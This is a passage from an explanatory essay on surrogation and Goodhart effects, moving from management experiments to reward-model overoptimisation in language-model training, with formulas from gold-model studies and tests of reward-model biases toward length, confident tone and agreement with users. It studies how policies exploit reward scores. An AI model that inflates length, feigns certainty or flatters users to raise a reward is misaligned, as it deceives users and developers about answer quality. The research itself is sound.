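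Bentley chose some positions in which one side was winning because it had more pieces, and others in which it was winning because its pieces were better placed. For example, one position had an engine score of 4.34 and a material count of 4, while another had an engine score of 4.36 and a material count of 0. An experienced player should bet about the same on both, so Bentley measured bias as the average bet on the first kind of position minus the average bet on the second.

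The players bet on ten positions in each of three rounds. They bet for themselves in the first and third rounds, and on behalf of a boss in the second. The boss judged four players at a time and divided a bonus among them. The boss saw the bets and the material counts, but not the boards, the engine scores or the results. Every player wrote a few sentences to explain each bet, but only one group knew that the boss would read these explanations.

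In the group whose explanations stayed private, bias rose in the second round. This looks like gaming, since a large bet on the side with more pieces would seem sensible to a boss who could see only the material count. But the bias did not return to its first-round level in the third round, when the boss was gone and the players were betting for themselves. Under Bentley's measure, this persistence counts as surrogation. In the group whose explanations the boss would read, the players kept betting much as they had in the first round.

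The third round is better evidence of surrogation than the water plant, because nobody was rewarding the bias any longer. But it doesn't fully settle what the players believed, since some may have kept betting out of habit from the previous round without changing their minds about chess. Asking the players directly how well the material count predicts the winner would have helped to distinguish habit from belief.

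If the players did change their minds, gaming can turn into surrogation, as people who first favoured the measure to please a boss later come to trust it. Surrogation may also start without a reward. William Tayler, one of the researchers who named the phenomenon, says in an interview for *Making your numbers* (Voyles, 2023) that incentives make surrogation worse, but that people also focus on an unrewarded number once they understand that someone is collecting it.

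Popular writing often uses "surrogation" both for mistaking a measure for the goal and for gaming the measure. The American bank Wells Fargo took the number of accounts per customer as a sign of customers' attachment to the bank, and its staff opened accounts without customers' permission. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* puts the number of these accounts at 3.5 million and calls the case a famous example of surrogation. But the staff were probably gaming the measure, since an employee who secretly opens an account for a customer can hardly think that the customer has become more attached to the bank. If anyone surrogated, it was more likely a manager who saw the number of accounts rise and concluded that the strategy was working.

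### Whether a concrete number displaces an abstract goal

The usual explanation of surrogation is that a number is concrete and a strategic goal is abstract. A manager can picture a customer satisfaction score more easily than what it would mean to "delight the customers". In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) looked for this difference in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They scanned people as they processed phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. Regions that were more active for concrete words than for abstract ones were also more active for measures than for strategy, while regions that were less active for concrete words showed the opposite pattern. They also found that greater brain activity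 and longer response times were associated with less surrogation.

The first result supports the idea that people process measures more concretely than goals. It is weaker evidence that this causes surrogation, because a phrase about a survey score is more concrete than a phrase about delight even to someone who never confuses the two. The second result is a correlation, so slower thinking may prevent surrogation, or people who already see the difference between a measure and a goal may have more to think about. Voyles writes in summary that watching a number move takes less energy than thinking about why you want it to move, which is a stronger claim than the correlation supports.

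Thinking carefully about a strategy may not be enough to prevent surrogation. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found, as they had predicted, that people who took part in selecting the strategy surrogated less. To their surprise, they did not find the same benefit from deliberating about the strategy, although deliberation is a key part of selecting one. They concluded that making the choice appeared to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. Perhaps people feel more committed to a goal they have chosen, and so keep it in mind.

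Bentley's experiment is also evidence that thinking about a decision is not enough to prevent surrogation. Every player had to write down reasons for every bet, and those whose reasons stayed private still became biased. The other players avoided surrogation, and the only difference was that they knew the boss would read their reasons. They had not chosen any strategy, so choosing the strategy is not always necessary to avoid surrogation.

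A later experiment had more success with flexible measurement systems, which let managers modify their own performance measures. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), by Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang, gives the example of a car company that measures innovation by counting the new features in each model. If customers start to care more about after-sales service, a manager with a flexible system can add a measure for that. Participants in the experiment made decisions about investing in new products, while the researchers varied whether the system was flexible and how fast the business environment was changing. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was changing faster and the investments had opportunity costs, meaning that money spent on one project was not available for another.

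Cheng, Chang and Wang told UNSW BusinessThink that flexibility works because it prompts managers to consider whether their measures are still appropriate, which reminds them that a measure and a strategy are different things. This could also explain the disappointing result for deliberation, because people can debate at length whether to compete on price or service without questioning the survey that will measure their success. Managers may need to think about the gap between the measure and the goal specifically, rather than just think harder. None of these experiments compared the two directly, so this is a guess.

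### Why the remedies differ

Reminding managers that a measure is imperfect may change the behaviour of those who have lost sight of the goal, but managers who game the measure already know this and exploit it. Letting managers change the measures could even make gaming easier, because they could replace a demanding measure with an easy one. To discourage gaming, a company has to change what managers gain from it.

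Strategic Finance gives the example of an IT help desk that judged technicians by the number of tickets they closed in a shift. Some picked the easy tickets and left difficult ones in the queue, sometimes for weeks. The managers responded by having technicians send short daily reports, so a technician who had closed few tickets could explain that one of them was complex and needed special qualifications. Because managers could now see more than the count, working on a hard ticket did less harm to a technician's evaluation, and technicians no longer felt they had to concentrate on the easy ones.

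Changing the rewards may do little for people who already surrogate. In the chess experiment, the bias outlasted the boss who had encouraged it. Similarly, if the help desk abolished its ticket target, technicians who had come to believe that closing tickets was the whole job might keep avoiding hard tickets. It is probably easier to prevent surrogation by introducing written reports along with a new measure than to correct it later. Paying people based on several measures might help with both problems, since it makes it harder to substitute a measure for the goal and less profitable to push up any one number.

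### The believer and the optimiser in AI training

All of these experiments tested managers, people standing in for managers, or chess players, not AI developers, so they cannot show how often developers mistake a reward score for the quality of the answers. Expertise may not protect developers from this mistake, though. Bentley's players had enough chess experience to know that position matters, but those in one group still gave too much weight to the number of pieces.

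In the experiments, the person who might confuse the measure with the goal also made the decisions that favoured the measure. A chess player who overrates material places the bets, and those bets should improve if the player recognises the mistake. In reward-model training, the developer may hold the mistaken belief, but updates to the policy do the optimising. If a developer realises halfway through a run that the reward model overrates confident prose, the run will keep making confident answers more probable until the developer stops it or changes what it optimises.

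Surrogation research is therefore more relevant to developers' decisions than to the optimisation itself. For example, developers must decide how much weight to give a score against other evidence before a launch, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update of April 2025. A developer who surrogates may let a run continue because the score is still rising, which gives the policy more time to exploit the reward model's errors.

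The remedies carry over unevenly for the same reason. Using several measures may help a manager remember that none of them is the goal. But a developer who uses three reward models will usually combine their scores into one number for training, which then pushes the policy to raise that number. This can still help if the three models make different errors, because the others may not overrate an answer that one does. The benefit doesn't come from reminding the developer that the scores aren't the goal. Showing the developer the three scores separately, along with readers' written comments on the answers, would be closer to what helped in the experiments with people. Whether it would reduce surrogation among developers is untested.

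Wells Fargo is a closer parallel than the experiments, because the people who pushed up the number of accounts were not necessarily the ones who believed in it. But the employees who opened the accounts knew the customers had not asked for them, and any of them could have told a manager. With a policy, the developer may have to discover the problem without such a warning.

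## Experiments with a stand-in for the true reward

Nobody can observe the intended objective, so a developer who trains a policy against a reward model cannot see when the answers stop improving. In experiments, researchers work around this by choosing a second reward model, usually a larger one, and defining its scores as the true reward, which they call the gold reward. They train a proxy reward model on the gold model's choices, optimise a policy against the proxy, and track both scores.

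The researchers set up both models themselves, so none of them mistakes the proxy for the goal. If the gold reward falls, that mistake cannot be the cause. The experiments therefore show optimisation pressure without reification, the reverse of the dispute over *g*.

### A gold model and its imitators

The founding study of this kind is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its gold model was a reward model from the InstructGPT project with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and its proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. A GPT-3 policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, which would have been expensive to collect from people. The researchers fitted the proxies to 90,000 of them and kept the rest to check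 the fit.

They then optimised against the proxies using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no explicit KL penalty. After the experiments, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one, to make the scores comparable.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

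KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI explains that the method roughly restricts a policy to the top 1/n of its answers. An exact restriction would have a divergence of log n, but the actual divergence is lower, at 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 10 for best-of-60,000. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall, so best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to reach the same divergence.

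Researchers can measure this without repeatedly drawing 60,000 answers. They draw one large pool, rank it by proxy score, and consider every possible group of n answers in the pool. They then average the gold scores of the answers with the highest proxy score in each group. An answer's rank determines the share of groups in which it has the highest proxy score.

### Where the curves peak

As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fitted the gold reward well when they measured distance by d, the square root of the KL divergence:

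best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and depend on the reward model. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where its value is α²/(4β). It returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its value there is β times that distance. The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

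Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. It falls back to zero when d reaches 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Best-of-n can therefore pass its peak, but it would rarely lose all of its gain. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

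The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because it implies an infinite slope at the start of training, which the researchers accept is probably wrong. However, the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold curves bent down less sharply. More data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

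A developer who distrusts the proxy reward would normally add a KL penalty. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward, on which it had an effect like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They attribute most of the downturn to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Ordinary independent noise could make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but could not make it fall.

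### How far the data allow a policy to go

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding a clean formula for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, meaning the largest divergence the developer allows, they found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly like

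√min(log M, K)

Their gold model was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The prompts came from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. A Qwen model answered each of 1,000 prompts 600 times, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and up to 300,000 comparisons. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons from two prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers to each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached.

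The theory behind the formula treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K reflects the diminishing returns to searching. The best of four draws from a normal distribution averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of 1,000 averages only 3.24. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-n, uses the same fact to show that any method of choosing among n answers, even one with perfect knowledge of their quality, has an expected gain of at most √(2 log n) standard deviations, where log n is roughly the KL divergence.

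M imposes a limit because comparisons provide information only about the answers they contain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even a policy that ranked those perfectly could do no better than pick the best of them.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. If 1% of answers were relevant to each prompt, 300,000 comparisons would give a pM of 3,000 and a budget of about 8 nats, or roughly best-of-8,000. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats. But p is a stylised quantity that nobody can measure in a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for adjusting the budget as data grows than for setting it initially.

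For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. log M explained 99.0%, a difference from √log M that was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, log M fitted this proxy slightly better than √log M. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted the two larger proxies better. The experiments therefore strongly support the claim that the peak gold reward grows slowly with more data, but give weaker evidence about the exact form of that growth.

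The formula levels off when K exceeds log M, whereas Gao's curves fall. They differ because the theory describes the best possible use of the comparisons. In the proof, the proxy reward for each answer is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so it already accounts correctly for uncertainty about that answer. Under any policy that relies on the same comparisons, the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward, so optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers the expected gold reward. An ordinary reward model can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar answer, and a developer's doubts about the score do not correct it.

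### What a developer gains by knowing that the score is noisy

Suppose a proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues give the expected gold reward of an answer with a particular score as

mean gold + (score − mean gold − mean noise) × V(gold) / (V(gold) + V(noise))

where V is the variance. With both means at zero and equal variances, an answer that scores 2 has an expected gold reward of 1. If the noise had three times the variance of the gold reward, the same answer would be worth only 0.5 on average. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage.

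When an answer scores 2, a developer who takes the score at face value expects a value of 2 but gets 1 on average, while one who knows the formula expects 1. Both choose the same answer because the formula multiplies every score by the same fraction, so an answer that scores 2 still has a higher expected value than one that scores 1.6. The second developer's expectation is more accurate, but users of both developers' models get answers of the same quality.

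Decision analysts call this kind of disappointment the optimiser's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In the paper's example, an executive chooses among three options that are all truly worth zero. The estimates are unbiased and have a standard deviation of one, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the executive will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2. It shrinks if the options' true values are further apart, because the noise then has less influence on which option has the highest estimate. A correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised the numbers for that case but left the pattern unchanged.

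Their remedy is to combine each estimate with prior expectations, using Bayes' rule, before choosing. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, recommends this to readers who evaluate charities and investments. Commenters on the post point out that the correction usually doesn't change which option comes first. If all the estimates are equally reliable and every option has the same prior, the corrected values keep the original order.

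The choice can change if some estimates are noisier than others. One commenter describes ten boxes of coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine have large errors, and the highest of them reads 60. Someone who takes the labels at face value will pick the box labelled 60, but all nine of those boxes contain 45 coins. Someone who knows which labels are unreliable can work out that 60 is probably an overestimate and take the box labelled 50 instead.

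Correct beliefs can also help a developer decide whether to accept the winner at all. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the optimiser's curse to systems that propose changes and keep the ones that test well. Suppose a change makes the system worse by one point, and the test has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and the test will then overstate its effect by 1.53 points on average. A developer who knows that most proposals are harmful can require a larger measured gain before accepting a change.

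Developers therefore have to know which of a reward model's scores are least reliable, not just that the scores contain noise. They then have to adjust the unreliable scores before optimising the policy against them. *From Curiosity to Caution* does something similar for best-of-n by selecting pessimistically, so that a high but doubtful score counts for less.

### A rare answer with the highest score

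Noise that affects all answers alike does less harm than an error that favours one answer. The economist Joshua Gans describes such an error in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). In his example, a policy can give only three answers to a prompt. The score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which is strongest in answer C.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Score |
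| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks good on ordinary samples from this policy. Its correlation with quality is 0.88, and it picks the better answer in 92% of comparisons between two different answers. Its only serious mistake is on C, which the starting policy gives once in 50 attempts.

Under best-of-n, C wins whenever it appears among the n answers, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^n. If C doesn't appear, A wins unless every answer is B. This gives the following averages.

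| Answers drawn | Chance that C wins | Average score | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.54 |

The first few extra draws help because they make it more likely that A appears and beats B. Average quality is highest at n = 4. After that, A is almost certain to appear, so further draws mainly make C more likely to appear. From n = 19 onwards, average quality is lower than with no selection.

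Reinforcement learning leads to the same result. With a KL penalty constant of 0.05, the best policy under the training objective has an average quality of 0.86. With a constant of 0.00625, A and C are about equally likely and the average quality is 0.65. Gans shows that the average approaches 0.4 as the penalty goes to zero, because the policy then gives C every time.

A developer who believes that the score is quality and one who knows that 40% of it is irrelevant would both get an average quality of 0.54 if they used best-of-64. The second developer would benefit from this knowledge only by acting on it, such as by stopping at n = 4 or changing the score that C receives.

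Knowing the average relationship between score and quality would not be enough either. If the second developer fitted a straight line to ordinary samples and used it to correct the scores, the line would predict a quality of 0.88 for A and 0.91 for C. The correction would make C look even better than its raw score does, because almost all the data come from A and B. Inspecting the answers that win the selection would be more useful, because C appears about once in 50 ordinary answers but about 36 times in 50 best-of-64 winners.

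A developer's beliefs still affect how much they choose to optimise. Going from n = 4 to n = 64 raises the average score from 0.613 to 0.635, so a developer who treats the score as quality itself has a reason to continue. One who doubts the score may ask for other evidence before generating 60 more answers per prompt. Reification can therefore increase the damage here, but only by leading a developer to optimise more.

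Gans uses the example in an argument about the stage at which developers should apply their preferences. If objectives are likely to change, he generally favours keeping a broadly capable model and selecting among its answers afterwards, for instance by best-of-n, because this makes it easier to switch to a new objective. Selecting afterwards doesn't protect against a bad score, though, since best-of-64 chooses C most of the time without changing the model's weights.

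### Errors with heavy tails

Answer C's score is only slightly higher than A's, but a reward model could also give a few answers scores that are far too high. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find that whether a KL penalty would limit the damage depends on how heavy the tail of the errors is. In a heavy tail, the probability of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

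If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer in a million. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand gains at least a point in average score, at a divergence of only about 0.006 nats. Quality does not improve, because the other 999 answers in every thousand are only as good as before. A higher threshold allows the same gain with a smaller divergence.

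The same trick fails if the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, because errors above 1,000 are then so improbable that producing them one time in a thousand would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats.

Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome, in which quality ends up no higher than it was before training, "catastrophic Goodhart". They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's expected quality grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty.

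To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models' scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and the one ambiguous case came from random strings, which no sensible policy would produce. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. This suggests that these reward models did not have heavy-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones might.

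More optimisation can lower quality even when a score's errors are light-tailed. In Gans's example quality falls although the errors are bounded and so have no tails. The score is 0.28 too low for A, 0.12 too low for B and 0.24 too high for C, which is the worst answer. The errors therefore depend on quality, which violates the independence assumption in the theorem for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it too. A developer who showed that a reward model's errors were light-tailed would still not know whether more optimisation would help.

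Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gao's successful prediction from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 seems to count against this, but the researchers fitted α and β using gold scores, which developers outside the laboratory don't have. Those developers can collect new human ratings as they go, which may tell them that they have passed the peak, but not beforehand where it will be. Maier and colleagues go on to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. That conclusion also depends on claims about how such systems would behave once optimisation went wrong, which the gold-model experiments do not address.

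### True only by definition

The gold model in Gao's experiments was itself a proxy. OpenAI researchers had trained it on people's comparisons during the InstructGPT project, and it had whatever faults those comparisons and the training process gave it. In the new experiments, the researchers defined its scores as the true reward, but this did not make it a better measure of helpfulness.

The paper notes that its experiments measure the damage caused by a mismatch between the proxy and the labels it learned from. They cannot detect overoptimisation caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. In an earlier project, for example, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball, without grasping it. The people who gave the feedback would have labelled this as success, so a perfect model of their labels would have rewarded it.

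Suppose that a gold model overrates confident prose, and the proxy learns to do the same. Optimisation will make the policy's answers more confident and raise both scores, so the experiment will record an improvement even if the answers have become less accurate. The 2023 conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* adds that the method can only give a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that it probably underestimates more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A likely reason is that similar models share more of their mistakes. Aouad and colleagues used a much larger gold model from a different family, which may reduce this problem, but mistakes that both models make would still go unnoticed.

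Many readers nevertheless describe the curves as showing a loss of true quality. Kwa and colleagues, for instance, cite Gao's results as evidence that with too much KL divergence "performance on the true utility starts to decrease". This is literally wrong, because the experiment measured the output of a 6-billion-parameter network, but it is probably harmless shorthand. They use the result to explain why developers penalise KL divergence, and their theorems would hold whatever the gold model measured.

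Aouad and colleagues use wording that is closer to reification. They describe the gold reward as an unobserved encoding of human preferences, then test their theory with a gold reward that they can observe for every answer. They also call the arrangement "a real-world annotation setup", although a model supplied all the labels. That description is accurate in one sense, since developers do use models to label training data. They are also careful at the end, where they list tests with human preferences as future work.

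By the standard applied to Gould's complaint about *g*, loose wording alone is not enough to show reification. The error would be to draw a conclusion that holds only if the gold model is the same thing as human judgement. Conclusions about the general shape of the curves don't depend on this. If a policy can overoptimise a proxy fitted to a network's perfectly consistent choices, it would be surprising if human choices, which are less consistent, offered better protection. But a developer who took the best KL budget from one of these curves and applied it to a model trained on human ratings would be assuming that people's judgements respond to optimisation in the same way as the gold model's scores. Neither study tested that assumption.

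## What reward models turn out to reward: length, flattery and style

Even without a gold model, a developer can test what a reward score responds to by changing a single feature of an answer, such as its length, and checking whether the score changes. A developer who assumes the score is helpfulness itself has little reason to run this test.

### Longer answers and higher scores

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained reward models on three datasets and used these to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack used technical questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, following instructions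 to make one better than the other.

Training raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The researchers sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. Gains within bands made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers.

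The WebGPT figure is uncertain because training made the answers so much longer that few length bands contained answers from both before and after training. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths stayed closer together and the share was 15%. The Stack figure may be high because those answers were already near the length limit, so there was little to gain from making them longer.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

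reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly the target length set for each dataset. Language models standing in for human judges then compared the new answers with the starting model's. The table shows how often the judges preferred the new answers.

| Dataset | Trained on the reward model | Trained on length alone | Length alone, no KL penalty | Longest of eight answers |
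| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 53% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 58% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 51% | 52% |

On this test, reward models fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons did about as well as a formula that counts tokens. A preference for longer answers among the judges probably doesn't explain this result alone. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gained almost nothing on WebGPT or RLCD (last column), although those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on length alone.

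Training on length must therefore have changed the answers in some other way. Singhal and colleagues hypothesise that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to write more descriptive answers instead. The results without the penalty fit this explanation on two of the three datasets. The experiment shows that the learned scores added little on this evaluation, but not that the answers improved only in length.

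### How a weak pattern became a strong one

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models' scores depended on length much more. Among eight answers to the same prompt, score and length correlated at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

To find out why, the researchers tracked the gap between the two answers' scores in each comparison during training. For most comparisons the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little about them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when people had chosen the shorter one. Length is easy for a network to detect, while the other reasons for people's choices are harder to learn, especially from inconsistent raters. A slight preference for longer answers in the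 data could therefore become the main thing the score measured.

The researchers balanced the data by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, but this did not always help. It worked well on Stack, where the correlation with length almost vanished and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model. The judges preferred these answers to those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on the balanced data predicted people's choices only 53% of the time, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

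### Why optimisation breaks the link between length and quality

A correlation between length and quality does no harm as long as writers write more only when they have more to say. If they use about 40 words for each useful point, a 400-word answer contains about ten points and a 200-word answer about five, so a reward model that only counted words would rank these answers well.

Suppose a policy can produce only five useful points on some topic. It can still reach 400 words by repeating itself and adding a summary, and its answer will get the same score as one with ten points. The correlation between length and useful points came from the writers' habits, which nothing in the training objective preserves. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Surface features such as length are also usually easier to produce than better reasoning, as Wang and colleagues point out, so training tends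 to shift towards them.

The reward model does not change while the policy is trained against it. It still ranks the original writers' answers as well as it did before, so a developer who retests it on those answers will miss the fault, which appears only in answers the policy has since learned to write.

A policy may have very little left to improve if it can't earn reward by writing longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the score, training did not raise the reward at all on WebGPT and Stack. It did on RLCD, but the judges preferred the resulting answers to those from standard training only 44% of the time.

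### Five reward models under test

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from their training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this and other known biases remained in five reward models that anyone can download. Three were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama and Qwen language models, and one came from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth, released by the OpenAssistant project in 2023, was built on a smaller network called DeBERTa. The Llama-based Skywork model was at the time first on RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models.

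To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems, whose answers are either right or wrong. For each problem, they collected a correct and an incorrect solution, both averaging under 200 words, then had a language model lengthen the correct one to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long. The table shows how often each model did so with each version, and with the long version after a correction the researchers developed.

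| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long, after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model has the classic bias towards long answers. It did no better than chance when solutions were of similar length, so its 83.7% accuracy on long solutions came from their length. The four newer models have the opposite bias. They scored a wrong answer above a right one more often when the right one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

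Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, length correlated with higher scores from all five models, including the four that penalised length in the controlled test. The longer answers in that collection may often have been better. To find out whether a model rewards length itself or better answers, a tester has to hold correctness fixed and change only the length.

### Hedging, flattery, answer order and style

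To test for overconfidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual and reasoning questions. When only the correct answer had this opening, the reward models ranked it above the wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. A policy trained against such scores would get higher rewards for sounding certain, whether or not it was right.

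The researchers tested only agreement with a user's stated answer, which they treat as a simple kind of sycophancy. They took questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. With that sentence added, the best model, Skywork on Qwen 8B, ranked the wrong answer first on 24% of these questions, compared with 58% for the AllenAI model and 63% for DeBERTa.

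These last two similar figures probably have different causes. When the user suggested the right answer instead, the AllenAI model ranked it first 99.6% of the time, so its score strongly favoured agreement with the user, whether the user was right or wrong. The DeBERTa model did so only 60% of the time, even though it had ranked the right answer first on all these questions without the suggestion. Part of its 63% may therefore be instability rather than agreement with the user.

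Moving the correct option among positions A to D also changed accuracy, with a standard deviation across positions of up to 28 points for DeBERTa. The newer models varied less, though one still reached 17 points on mathematics. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, DeBERTa tended to favour the last option and the others the first.

The evidence that reward models are biased towards particular language models' writing styles is weaker. The researchers compared the probability of each of 4,800 answers under one language model with its probability under nine others. If a reward model's scores rise with this relative probability, it may be rewarding that language model's style. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The test did not control for answer quality, so if the answers that suited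 a particular language model also tended to be better, a reward model unaffected by style would produce a similar correlation.

### Which biases a simple correction removed

The correction changes the list of numbers that a reward model computes for an answer just before scoring it. For length, the researchers averaged these lists separately over the long and short solutions, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents the difference between long and short. They then removed the part of every answer's list that lies along this direction and computed the score from what was left.

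This reduced the length bias in most of the models and brought the average penalty for hedging close to zero. It also reduced the effect of answer order in some models, especially DeBERTa. With the length correction, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. A reward model can therefore lose a bias and still score answers poorly. The corrected DeBERTa model, for example, scores long and short solutions alike, but its scores do not separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

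The correction for hedging also weakened a useful preference. By the researchers' standard, a reward model should score a plain correct answer above the same answer with a hedge. On mathematics questions that the Llama-based Skywork model ranked correctly, it scored the plain answer higher every time before the correction but only 60% of the time afterwards.

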